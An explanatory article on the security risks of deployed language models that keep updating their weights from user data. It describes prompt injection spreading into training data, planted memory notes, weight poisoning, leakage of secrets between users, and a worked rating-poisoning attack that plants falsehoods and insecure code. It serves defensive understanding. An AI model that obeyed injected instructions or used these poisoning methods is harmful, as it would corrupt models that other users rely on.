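# Safety risks of letting deployed AI models update their own weights

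## How a deployed model's weights can keep changing

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Companies normally finish training a model before they release it, and the weights then stay fixed, so every user gets the same model. Some products and research systems instead keep training the model while people use it, based on what those people type, rate, accept and ignore. In some of these systems, no person approves each change before it takes effect.

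Continual learning is the general name for learning that goes on after release, without retraining the model from scratch. A company that manages it gets a product that improves with use, but some of the training data comes from strangers, and the version that passed safety tests may no longer be the one in service.

### What changes when a model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit affects another. A model learns when it updates those weights, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

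The basic way to change a model's weights is the gradient step. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what they want. Each weight's gradient is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. To lower the loss, the step moves each weight in the direction opposite its gradient, using w′ = w − η × g, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. One step changes all the weights being trained at once. An update is any change to the weights of a model already in use, and it may take one step or many thousands. At chosen moments, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can compare versions and go back to an old one.

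Training on new material tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, developers often leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to it. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a large grid of the model's weights, W, fixed and adds to it the product of two thin grids, B × A. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 in total, less than half a percent as many. An adapter takes up about as much memory as one short phone video, according to the site Transformer, so a company can keep a different one for each customer. Adapters suit small changes but work poorly for large new skills, according to the same site.

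Much of what looks like learning in a chatbot happens without any change to the model's weights. A chatbot "remembers" a user's job because the software around the model stores notes from earlier chats in a database and adds them to the model's input as text. Searching the web or a company's files works the same way. Deleting the notes leaves the model exactly as it was. Praising an ordinary chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights either. The distinction matters for safety because a person can read and erase a stored note, whereas a weight update is spread across a great many numbers that mean nothing individually.

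### The stages of an update

Products that learn from their users all run a version of the same loop. Code editors are the clearest examples because programmers accept or reject suggestions all day.

1. **Collect.** The product records what users do. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests the programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Many of those requests end in a suggestion that somebody takes or leaves.

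2. **Filter.** Some records are ambiguous, private, junk or malicious, and the developer tries to drop them. Software can do this too: GitHub used language models as graders to remove ambiguous or uninformative samples when it trained the model behind its own edit suggestions.

3. **Turn the records into a training signal.** A click has to become a number. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of the loop, does it very simply: if the user presses the Tab key the suggestion counts as accepted, and if ten seconds pass without that, or the user edits something else, it counts as rejected. Chat products can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for preference tuning, which makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

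4. **Change the weights.** Gradient steps raise the probability of outputs that earned a high reward and lower the probability of the rest. The steps may alter the whole model or only an adapter.

5. **Test.** The new checkpoint goes through a set of automatic tests, to catch anything it now does worse than its predecessor.

6. **Deploy.** The new checkpoint replaces the old one, users respond to it, and their responses feed the next round.

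The reward chosen at stage 3 determines what the model will become. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, developers who want a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it can assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward drifts toward showing nothing in doubtful cases, without being given a rule for when to do so. The production version uses a more complicated reward, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

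This kind of training also gives companies a reason to deploy often, because the formula that turns rewards into gradient steps holds only for outputs from the current model. After each update, the existing data comes from the previous model, and the cleanest way to get new data is to release the new checkpoint to users. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took an hour and a half to two hours, which leaves little time for review.

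All six stages can run without a person. Recording is automatic, a model can do the filtering, a formula computes the reward, and software runs the gradient steps. People have traditionally handled testing and deployment, but a script can compare test scores with a threshold and release any model that passes. People still design this process, but what matters for safety is whether a person approves each change before it takes effect. Updating is autonomous when no one does. Writing the filter beforehand or checking charts after an update does not count as approval.

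The definition does not settle every case. Someone who approves five checkpoints a day based on a single score has formally approved each change, but has probably learned little about any of them. Published descriptions can also be too vague to show whether a system fits the definition. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, goes through a cycle of this kind as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says of the last stage only that "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint." It does not specify whether a person or a script judges the results.

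### Three ways of learning in use

The loop just described is shared retraining on user signals. One training run uses many people's behaviour, and all of them then receive the changed weights. The scope of an update is where the changed weights apply: to one session, one user, one organisation or everyone. Shared retraining usually covers everyone who uses the product, including people who contributed no data. But a company can also run the same loop on one customer's data and keep the result for that customer. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average.

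Test-time training works on a much shorter timescale. The model changes its weights while it is answering, using the input it has just received. If a puzzle comes with a few solved examples, the system makes more by rotating and flipping them, takes some gradient steps on them, answers the new puzzle with the altered weights, and then discards the changes. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a small model solved none of a handful of abstract grid puzzles when it only read the examples, but solved all of them after test-time training with the best hand-made settings. The perfect score was guaranteed because the researchers had picked puzzles that this method could solve, but the score of zero without training is still informative.

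Some designs build test-time training into the network itself. Google's Titans, which Transformer describes, attaches a small memory module to a larger core model. The module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the core stays fixed. The changes affect only one session if the system discards them at the end. If it saves them, they also affect later sessions for that user or anyone else who gets the saved weights. Test-time training is inherently autonomous because no person can approve a change that happens in the middle of an answer. Attackers can also exploit it, since whoever supplies the input supplies the training data.

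The third way is for the model to write its own training data. Zweiger and colleagues built a system that does this, SEAL, around what they call a self-edit. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit broadly, as an executable procedure by which a system modifies itself to perform better later. In principle that could be any code, including code that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model. In both studies, though, the model produces only training examples and settings such as the learning rate, and a fixed routine applies them.

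To learn facts with SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, a list of statements that follow from the passage or restate it. The researchers train a LoRA adapter on those statements, then score the self-edit by how well the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In each of two rounds, they tested five candidate self-edits for each of 50 passages and trained the model to write more like the best ones.

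The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training. Training on the passage alone raised that to only 33.5%, while training on the passage plus the model's own implications raised it to 39.7%. After the two rounds of practice at writing implications, the model reached 47.0%, slightly better than the 46.3% it reached with implications written by GPT-4.1, a far stronger model. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding the implications.

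SEAL is still some way from being a product. Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because each one requires training and testing a model. During practice, the method also needs a set of questions and answers for every passage, which real conversations don't come with. When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones slowly declined. The method produces an adapter, which its owner could load for one user or merge into the model that everyone gets. The change is meant to last, unlike changes from the usual kind of test-time training.

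### What updates often in late 2026

Frequent updating is best documented in coding tools. Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site, dates Cursor's account of the five-hour cycle to March 2026. The product has since become Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Code suits frequent updating because feedback is quick and fairly reliable. A programmer keeps the edit or undoes it, and the program runs or fails.

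Tools for business customers are moving in the same direction within single organisations. In November 2026 Microsoft added features to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, that let customers train supported models on their own data by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) describes a companion feature in which experts rate and comment on what an AI agent did, so people are part of this training loop, at least as a source of feedback.

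The leading chat models still appear to have fixed weights between releases. Transformer said so without qualification in January 2026. Later that year, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reached the same conclusion. It reported that systems that save memories and revise their own instructions, usually with human approval, were already spreading, but that routinely changing the weights was harder and few teams trusted it. xAI also followed the traditional order of training before release for its next chat model. On 10 November, Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished its first phase of training and entered reinforcement learning, ahead of a limited rollout, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

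One possible exception also comes from xAI. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a news item on a shop's website, says the February 2026 version of Grok had a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that improved it every week from real-world use. This evidence is thin, because weekly improvement could mean weights retrained on user data, but it could equally mean new instructions, better tools, or checkpoints that engineers prepared and approved in the usual way.

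### Why companies want models that keep learning

The most obvious reason to keep updating a deployed model's weights is maintenance. When an AI agent fails today, someone files a ticket and patches the instructions, and a similar failure occurs a month later. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on turning such failures into lasting improvements, by changing weights or by other means. It gives two other reasons. A system that rereads a customer's documents at the start of every session makes the customer pay for each reading, and some expert judgement can be conveyed through examples and corrections but not written down as rules.

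Continual learning has already shown some measured benefit outside language models. Feuerriegel (2026) tested it in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, and found cost-related indicators more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. This shows that continual learning can help, but predicting machine failures from sensor readings is a much narrower task than conversation, so the result is little guide to how much it would help a chatbot.

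People disagree about whether language models need weight updates to get these benefits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, thinks they do. He imagines a line of saxophone students who have never played, each leaving written notes for the next. He argues that however long the line, the last student will not play well at the first attempt, because the skill eventually has to go into the brain. Others, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expect larger models with longer notes to become indistinguishable from models that learn. The frequent retraining of coding tools suggests that companies with good feedback already find weight updates worthwhile, even without a general solution.

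Patel also argues that sellers could charge more for a model that keeps learning. Customers can currently switch AI models at almost no cost, but leaving one that had spent months learning how their firm works would be like dismissing an experienced employee.

Pooling what a model learns across customers would be even more valuable. A fix that one firm's engineers taught the model could help every other firm the next day. The developer with the most users would collect the most experience, improve its model fastest and attract more users. Patel therefore expects developers to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

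Serving costs also favour updating one shared set of weights. Hardware runs a large model efficiently only when it handles many requests at once with the same weights, more than about 2,400 for one well-known design by Patel's rough estimate. Serving a single user from a private copy of the full weights could need a hundred times as much computing. A large organisation could generate enough requests to run its own copy efficiently, and adapters reduce the problem for everybody else, but one shared set of weights is still cheapest. Merging lessons from many customers into that set is technically harder than updating one customer's copy, though Patel expects developers to solve this in time. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to choose updates with the widest scope, in which any customer's sessions can change the model that all the others use.

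## What learning adds to the ways a model can be attacked

Even when a released model's weights are fixed, attackers can influence it through the text it reads, the tools it uses and the notes its software keeps. If the product also trains on what people do, attackers can influence the weights too. An update outlasts the session that caused it and can affect people who had no part in that session.

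### Four attacks compared

The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Zombie Agents* (2026) treats an agent's state as its weights and its stored memory. If neither changes, injected instructions can affect only the session in which the model reads them.

Injection does more damage when the model has tools, because the hidden instructions can make it send messages, run code or delete files. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from leaking data to "operational exploitation". The instructions still disappear when the session ends, but by then the model may already have taken actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

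A malicious note planted in an assistant's stored memory can steer a session that starts weeks later. Attackers can plant one without breaking into the database. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) lists several methods, including MINJA, which gets an agent to store malicious records using only queries, and MemoryGraft, which puts the material in outside content that the agent reads and remembers.

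Weight poisoning changes the weights themselves, usually through training data that the attacker chose for its effect.

| Attack | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Can anyone read it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Until the text leaves the model's input, usually at the end of the session | The user of that session | Yes, in the session's text | End the session or delete the text |
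| Misuse of tools | The control ends with the session, but its consequences may be permanent | The user and anyone the action affects | Yes, if the software logs tool calls | Withdraw access and repair the damage, where possible |
| Planted notes | Until someone deletes the note | Everyone whose sessions use that memory | Yes, though a harmless-looking note may not stand out | Delete the note and whatever the agent derived from it |
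| Weight poisoning | Until later training overwrites it or the owner restores older weights | Everyone within the scope of the update | No, testers can only look for its effects on behaviour | Roll back to a clean checkpoint or retrain |

One hidden instruction can pass through all four rows of the table. An agent reads it on a web page, obeys it by calling a tool and saves a summary as a note. The record of the session then enters the next training run. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that the same content may be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it has become a rule or a skill. Checking each answer separately therefore misses the step where the content gained its influence.

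Weight poisoning also has drawbacks for the attacker. Poisoned data has to get through the filter, affect the model despite being mixed with everybody else's data, and survive the tests. The attacker may also have to wait for the next checkpoint to find out whether it worked, whereas a prompt injection works or fails at once.

### Why deleting the data does not undo an update

Deleting a training example does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Anthropic tells users in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that a deleted conversation "will not be used for future model training". This promise covers later models and does not remove what a model has already learned from the conversation.

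Subtracting a bad example's effect is hard because every gradient step starts from the weights that the previous step left. Suppose a model has one weight, now at 0, and training moves it halfway towards each new example. A bad example at 10 moves the weight to 5, and a legitimate one at 0 then brings it back to 2.5. Subtracting the 5 that the bad example added would leave the weight at −2.5, but without the attack it would have stayed at 0. Although the right correction is easy to find for one weight and two steps, the only general way to get it exactly right for billions of weights and thousands of steps is to go back to a point before the bad example and train again without it.

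Machine unlearning methods try to approximate retraining with less computation, but they have worked poorly against poisoned data. Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current methods "provide limited benefit over retraining". *MUBox* (2025), which tested unlearning on image classifiers, found that success depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One method worked with 2,500 poisoned images but could not preserve the classifier's accuracy with 5,000. Those tests also assumed the owner already knew which images were poisoned.

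In practice, the owner may find only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even full retraining then fails, because the remaining poison puts the planted behaviour back into the new model. Their method, designed for this situation, reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. Partial repair is therefore possible, but the model still loses some accuracy.

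Rollback is more dependable, since a checkpoint saved before the attack contains none of it, but it discards everything the model has learned since. On the five-hour cycle that Cursor described for its coding agent, going back to before an attack that began three weeks ago means undoing about 100 updates. Engineers also have to work out when the attack began, which is hard if it was gradual. They cannot simply replay the honest data from those weeks, because it records responses to other versions of the model, and the usual reward formula does not hold for such data. Rolling back one customer's adapter loses far less, because it only discards what the model learned for that customer.

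Checking that a repair has worked is a separate problem. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that one successful attempt is enough to prove an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the attack's influence might resurface, including anything the agent built from it. They found little research on repairing what the agent built, or on testing a repaired system after it starts learning again.

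### The entry points that learning opens

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, separate attackers who can "append" to a system's training data from those who can "write" to it. Appending means sending new data through the normal channels, which any user of a learning product can do. Writing means altering what is already there, which normally takes a break-in or an insider. Four of the entry points below need only the ability to append:

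- Typed text can go straight into the training set. This includes conversations, corrections and uploaded files.
- Ratings cost one click each, and the rated answer can look entirely innocent. Experiments have found that honest ratings dilute malicious ones poorly.
- Behavioural signals include accepting, undoing and ignoring a suggestion. A script that accepts every insecure piece of code and ignores the safe ones leaves the same kind of record as a programmer with bad habits.
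- Web pages and tool results become training data when an agent reads them and the product saves the session. Their authors can influence the model without ever having an account.

The other two need write access:

- The training code and its credentials control the reward, the filter and the release. A company that updates continually keeps this machinery running, with standing permission to replace the weights in service. Someone who stole that permission could change the reward formula and would not need to supply any data.
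- Stored checkpoints are files, and an intruder can alter or replace them. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from a software security organisation, also warns of model files containing malicious code that runs when somebody loads them. A tampered checkpoint is especially dangerous if it is the one kept for rollback.

Prompt injection can also poison a model's weights. OWASP describes an attacker using prompt injection to insert misleading data where filtering is inadequate. In a product that learns, a session in which the model obeyed a hidden instruction may enter the training set as an example of normal work. If the user accepts the result, the next gradient step makes the model more likely to obey similar instructions.

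### Leakage between users

The same shared updates that let one user change another user's model can also leak secrets. If an engineer pastes an unreleased design into a chat and the shared model trains on it, the model could later reveal the design to a competitor who asks a question it answers, without anyone hacking anything. With fixed weights, stealing a document through prompt injection requires the document, the hostile instructions and some means of sending data out to be in the same session. If the model learns from its users through shared weights, the owner and the competitor can be in different sessions, months apart, and the secret can leak through the model's ordinary answers.

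*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) showed how an attacker can find phrases from the new training data by comparing a model before and after an update. Training on a phrase makes its words more probable, so the method searches for the phrases whose probabilities rose most.

In one test, researchers trained a small network on 20 million tokens (pieces of text) of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics added. When they compared the two versions to find likely continuations of the word "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. The phrase appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the updated network did not find it among the top 10,000 results.

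Updating an existing model leaked more about a planted phrase than retraining from scratch did, which is a concern for products that train continually. Deleting data can also expose it. If a company responds to an erasure request by releasing a model retrained without that person's data, anyone who still has the old version can compare the two and recover what was removed.

These experiments used small networks, and the attacker could see the full word probabilities of both versions. Chat products normally return only text and retire old versions, which makes this attack harder. Those practices don't stop a model from repeating a memorised secret when asked the right question, and at least one agent has repeated secrets after its model was retrained.

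Stored memories can leak too, but they are much easier to check than weights. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted private facts in an agent's workspace, such as a half-completed loan application in a file with a neutral name. They then searched the memory stores to see whether the facts had reached the user's own store or somebody else's. Testers can't search weights this way. They can ask the model about a secret, but failing to extract it does not show that the weights don't contain it.

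OWASP recommends keeping information from users in a database, where a company can change it without retraining the whole model. Companies also limit whose data they use. Anthropic, for example, lets consumers choose whether their chats can train future models, and its 2025 change did not apply to business plans. Patel expects customers who share their sessions to get discounts, which would partly compensate them for accepting this risk.

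### Early attacks on systems that kept learning

Spam filters had the same problem long before chatbots did. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The paper assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. An attacker sends messages containing an entire English dictionary, and the filter correctly learns that these are spam. Ordinary words then count as evidence of spam, so the filter starts blocking legitimate mail.

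With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people. They made up about 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words, since each contained tens of thousands. An attacker who knew what a particular message would contain, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. Every attack email had the right label, so checking the labels would not have helped.

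Network monitoring proved vulnerable to slower attacks. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested a detector that learned the normal traffic of a large American research network and raised an alarm when traffic departed from it. An attacker could add junk traffic to train the detector to treat large swings as normal. When the attacker added an average of 10% extra traffic along the targeted route for one week, the detector missed 24% of later attacks, up from 4%. In a slower version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. In a follow-up, *Antidote* (2009), the group evaluated three poisoning schemes and developed a defence.

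The same weakness has reappeared in defences built on language models. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks a defence that writes a new rule after each harmful incident. The attacker stages a genuine incident, and the defence responds with a rule that blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. As with the dictionary emails, the system learns something true but applies it too widely.

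### A worked example: dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can push one of the simplest learning systems, a running average with a filter. The system stores a number c, its idea of normal. When a new data point x arrives, it updates

c ← c + η(x − c)

where η is the learning rate. It rejects any x further than r from c. Honest points centre on 0. The attacker supplies a share p of the data, knows c, and always sends c + r, the most extreme value that the filter will accept.

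An attacker's point moves c up by ηr. An honest point moves it, on average, by −ηc, back towards 0. Assuming that the filter accepts all the honest points, the average change per point is

p·ηr − (1 − p)·ηc

The average stops moving when this is zero, which gives a resting shift of

c = p·r/(1 − p)

For r = 10, an attacker with 1% of the data shifts the average by 0.10, which raises the filter's upper limit from 10 to 10.1. An attacker with 30% shifts the average by 4.3, which raises the limit to 14.3, so harmful points at 14 now pass as normal. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the learning rate, so learning more slowly only delays it.

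The formula also gives the minimum share an attacker needs. Getting a point at 12 past the filter requires a shift of 2, which takes a share of at least 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%. With a smaller share, the attacker will not reach that shift on average, however long the attack continues.

The analysis assumes that the filter accepts every honest point, which makes the system look safer than it is. As c moves up, the filter begins to reject honest points on the far side, which would have pulled c back the most. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule that stops the learning and restores a safe state if the filter rejects more than a set share of honest points. With that limit at 1%, the attacker can shift c by at most 0.20 when supplying 1% of the points and 4.4 when supplying 30%, so most of the protection remains.

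If p = 1, as when an adapter learns from a single user who is the attacker, no honest data pulls the average back. With η = 0.05, each accepted point moves c by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so 100 points move it by 50, five times the filter's radius. The filter rejects none of these points because it measures distance from a centre that the attacker is moving.

A longer memory would make the attack harder. If the system started with 20 points and gave each new point less weight as its data grew, the attacker would need more than 2,900 points to shift it as far. But the system would also become steadily worse at following genuine changes, which is the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov confirmed the danger of a short memory in tests on recorded web traffic. An attacker who controlled all the new data could get each of 20 kinds of attack accepted by overwriting a number of points equal to at most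 35% of the original training set's size.

Widening the scope of an update therefore reduces one risk and increases another. An attacker has less influence over a shared model because other users also supply training data, but any attack that succeeds affects everyone. A private model reaches few people, but an attacker may supply all of its data. A company's own adapter lies in between. If 20 equally active employees train it, one hijacked account supplies 5% of the data and shifts the average by 0.53. In a team of three, that account supplies a third of the data and shifts the average by 5. The attacker's share could be larger in practice, since a script can easily produce more data than a person.

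Some users will deliberately train away their own copy's safeguards, but private adapters can also harm unsuspecting users, because a stranger's web pages could supply much of what an adapter learns. Merging private adapters into a shared model would combine the two risks. Suppose a company averages one value from each of 100 customers' adapters, where the attacker's value is 50 and the other 99 are 0. The shared value becomes 0.5, five times the shift that an attacker with the same 1% share could achieve by attacking the shared average directly. The attacker can push it higher by continuing to train the private copy.

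### How far an average can stand for a neural network

The update rule in the example is a gradient step. If a model has a single weight c and its loss is half the squared distance between c and x, the gradient is c − x, and stepping against it gives c ← c + η(x − c). Honest data also pulls against malicious data in any other model trained with gradient steps.

Unlike the average, a large network has so many weights that it can learn one thing without giving up another. Every honest point counteracts the attacker's effect on the average, but honest conversations about cooking may do nothing to correct a false claim about a rare medicine in a network. An attacker with a tiny share of all the data may supply nearly everything the model sees on one obscure subject. In that case, the attacker's share of the data on that subject is a better estimate of p than their share of all the data.

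Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured something close to this with planted five-word phrases. They scored how much more likely an update made each phrase, on a scale with a maximum of 5. In retrained models, one phrase scored about 3.0 whether the update added no other text or as much harmless new text as the original training set held. The phrase was equally common in the final data in both cases. In a model updated without retraining, a further round of training on harmless text alone cut the score from 3.3 to 0.26. Later honest data can therefore weaken what a network has learned, as it does in the average, but honest data in the same update may give little protection.

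Text also has no obvious equivalent of r. A filter can measure how unusual a sentence is, but rejecting unusual sentences may remove useful text and still let ordinary-looking harmful text through.

Some networks are harder to poison than average. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked neural networks that detect abnormal behaviour in industrial equipment. The networks learned what was normal from sensor readings and kept retraining on new ones. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could poison it gradually, as long as no reading set off an alarm. The poisoning worked for a limited range of attacks, but on data from a real water-treatment system the detector withstood all ten relevant ones. Physical laws probably helped, because a false water level has to agree with the readings from pumps and valves. A chatbot's training data has no such check, since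 a conversation that gives bad advice can be as coherent as one that gives good advice.

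## Data poisoning through user ratings

Users can poison a model that learns from their ratings, even though a rating records only whether somebody liked an answer the model wrote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used only prompts and ratings to make a small language model favour an invented animal, fake financial news and insecure code. The paper's 2026 version, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds tests that make the attack's limits much clearer.

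### How a rating changes the weights

For most of their experiments, Hillel and colleagues used a method of preference tuning called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which suits chat products because it can learn from a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to lower this loss:

L(θ) = E[1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))], where r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

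- x is the user's prompt, y is the model's answer, and f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- E means the average over all the rated examples.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
- r compares the two. It starts at 0, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if the answer becomes less likely.
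- z is the average of r over all the answers the model in training might give to x, so it measures how far the model has moved from the reference on that prompt.
- β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the model moves away from the reference. The researchers used 0.1.
- σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, using σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The loss formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. If a user gives an answer a thumbs-up, r and z are both 0 at the start, so the loss on this example is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If training doubles the answer's probability while z stays near 0, r becomes log 2, or about 0.69, and the loss falls to 1 − σ(0.069), or about 0.483. After a thumbs-down, the same doubling would raise the loss to 0.517, so training makes the answer less likely.

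Another common method, DPO (direct preference optimization), learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β × (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))]

This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the preferred one hardly becomes more likely.

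### Why ratings seemed safe

Hillel and colleagues give three reasons why developers considered ratings low-risk. Many people rate answers, so honest ratings should outweigh a few malicious ones. Earlier research had mostly found that preference tuning changed a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, but not its factual knowledge. And users can't write the answers they rate, so someone who wants to teach the model a falsehood has no obvious way to get it into the training data.

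Meta's experience fits the view that ratings mainly affect style. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would earn a Love, then trained the chatbot to score well on it. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more Loves, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone or style. They left adversarial examples in the reward model's training data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

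Researchers already knew that poisoned feedback could corrupt a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites seven experimental studies of such poisoning from 2023 to 2025. One of them, *PoisonBench* (2024), is a benchmark with attacks that insert chosen content into a model's answers and attacks that weaken its alignment. In most of this work, the attacker has more power than a user and controls both the prompt and the answer, as a dishonest contractor who writes training data might.

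Some studies restrict the attacker to flipping labels, which means switching which of two existing answers is marked as better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analysed the fewest flips needed to steer a reward model towards a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) developed ways to pick a small set of labels that would do the most damage if flipped. But choosing the best labels to flip requires access to the dataset, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

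### How a user gets a false answer into the data

An ordinary user can get the model to write a falsehood. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, the attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true sentence and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up if it picks the false one and a thumbs-down if it picks the true one. In a stronger version, the prompt also contains the question the attacker expects other people to ask, so training associates the false answer with that question.

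The attacker could tell the model to repeat the falsehood, but rating the output would change the model very little. This is because a model that follows instructions would already repeat it almost every time, and training can hardly make a near-certain answer more likely.

A simple case with only two possible answers shows how much uncertainty helps. Let p be the probability of the false answer, and let a single weight, s, set the odds between the two. A gradient step on a thumbs-up for the false answer raises s by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The false answer appears in a share p of attempts, so the average effect of an attempt is proportional to

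p × (1 − p)

The expected effect of giving the false answer a thumbs-up is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The effect is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It is only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, because each rating barely changes the model, or when p is 0.01, because the false answer rarely appears. Giving the true answer a thumbs-down as well doubles the effect at every value of p, so the attack still works best when p is one half.

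In tests of real models, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time over 150 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The average effect in this simple mathematical model is largest at an even split, but even at 68% it is 87% of that maximum. The GPT-5 test measured only whether the model would go along with the request, and the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

### What the ratings taught

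The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for it on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset used to represent honest users. One person submitting one rating a minute could produce 200 in under three and a half hours.

One set of poisoned ratings rewarded the claim that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The researchers then asked the model to choose between that claim and a true alternative, without telling it to pick at random. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attack prompts had included the question. The 2025 version of the paper gives the starting rate as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, while the 2026 version gives only 5%.

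The researchers also tested an attacker who could write the training examples directly. That attacker reached 97%, so preference tuning can teach a model more than style. An attacker with only prompts and ratings raised the rate from its starting point by about two-thirds as much. The model was choosing between two options, so random guessing would score 50%. At 51%, the weaker attack had removed the model's preference for the truth but given it little preference for the falsehood.

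| Planted behaviour | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Free answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | Little effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

The fake news included a claim that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, had dropped 9% in a day. The starting rate for the fake news was high because small models often guess when a financial question is ambiguous. The insecure code switched off the check that confirms a program is connected to the right website, which can let someone on the network intercept the data. The 2025 version of the paper says the 53% result took poisoning 40% of the training data, but the 2026 version says 10%.

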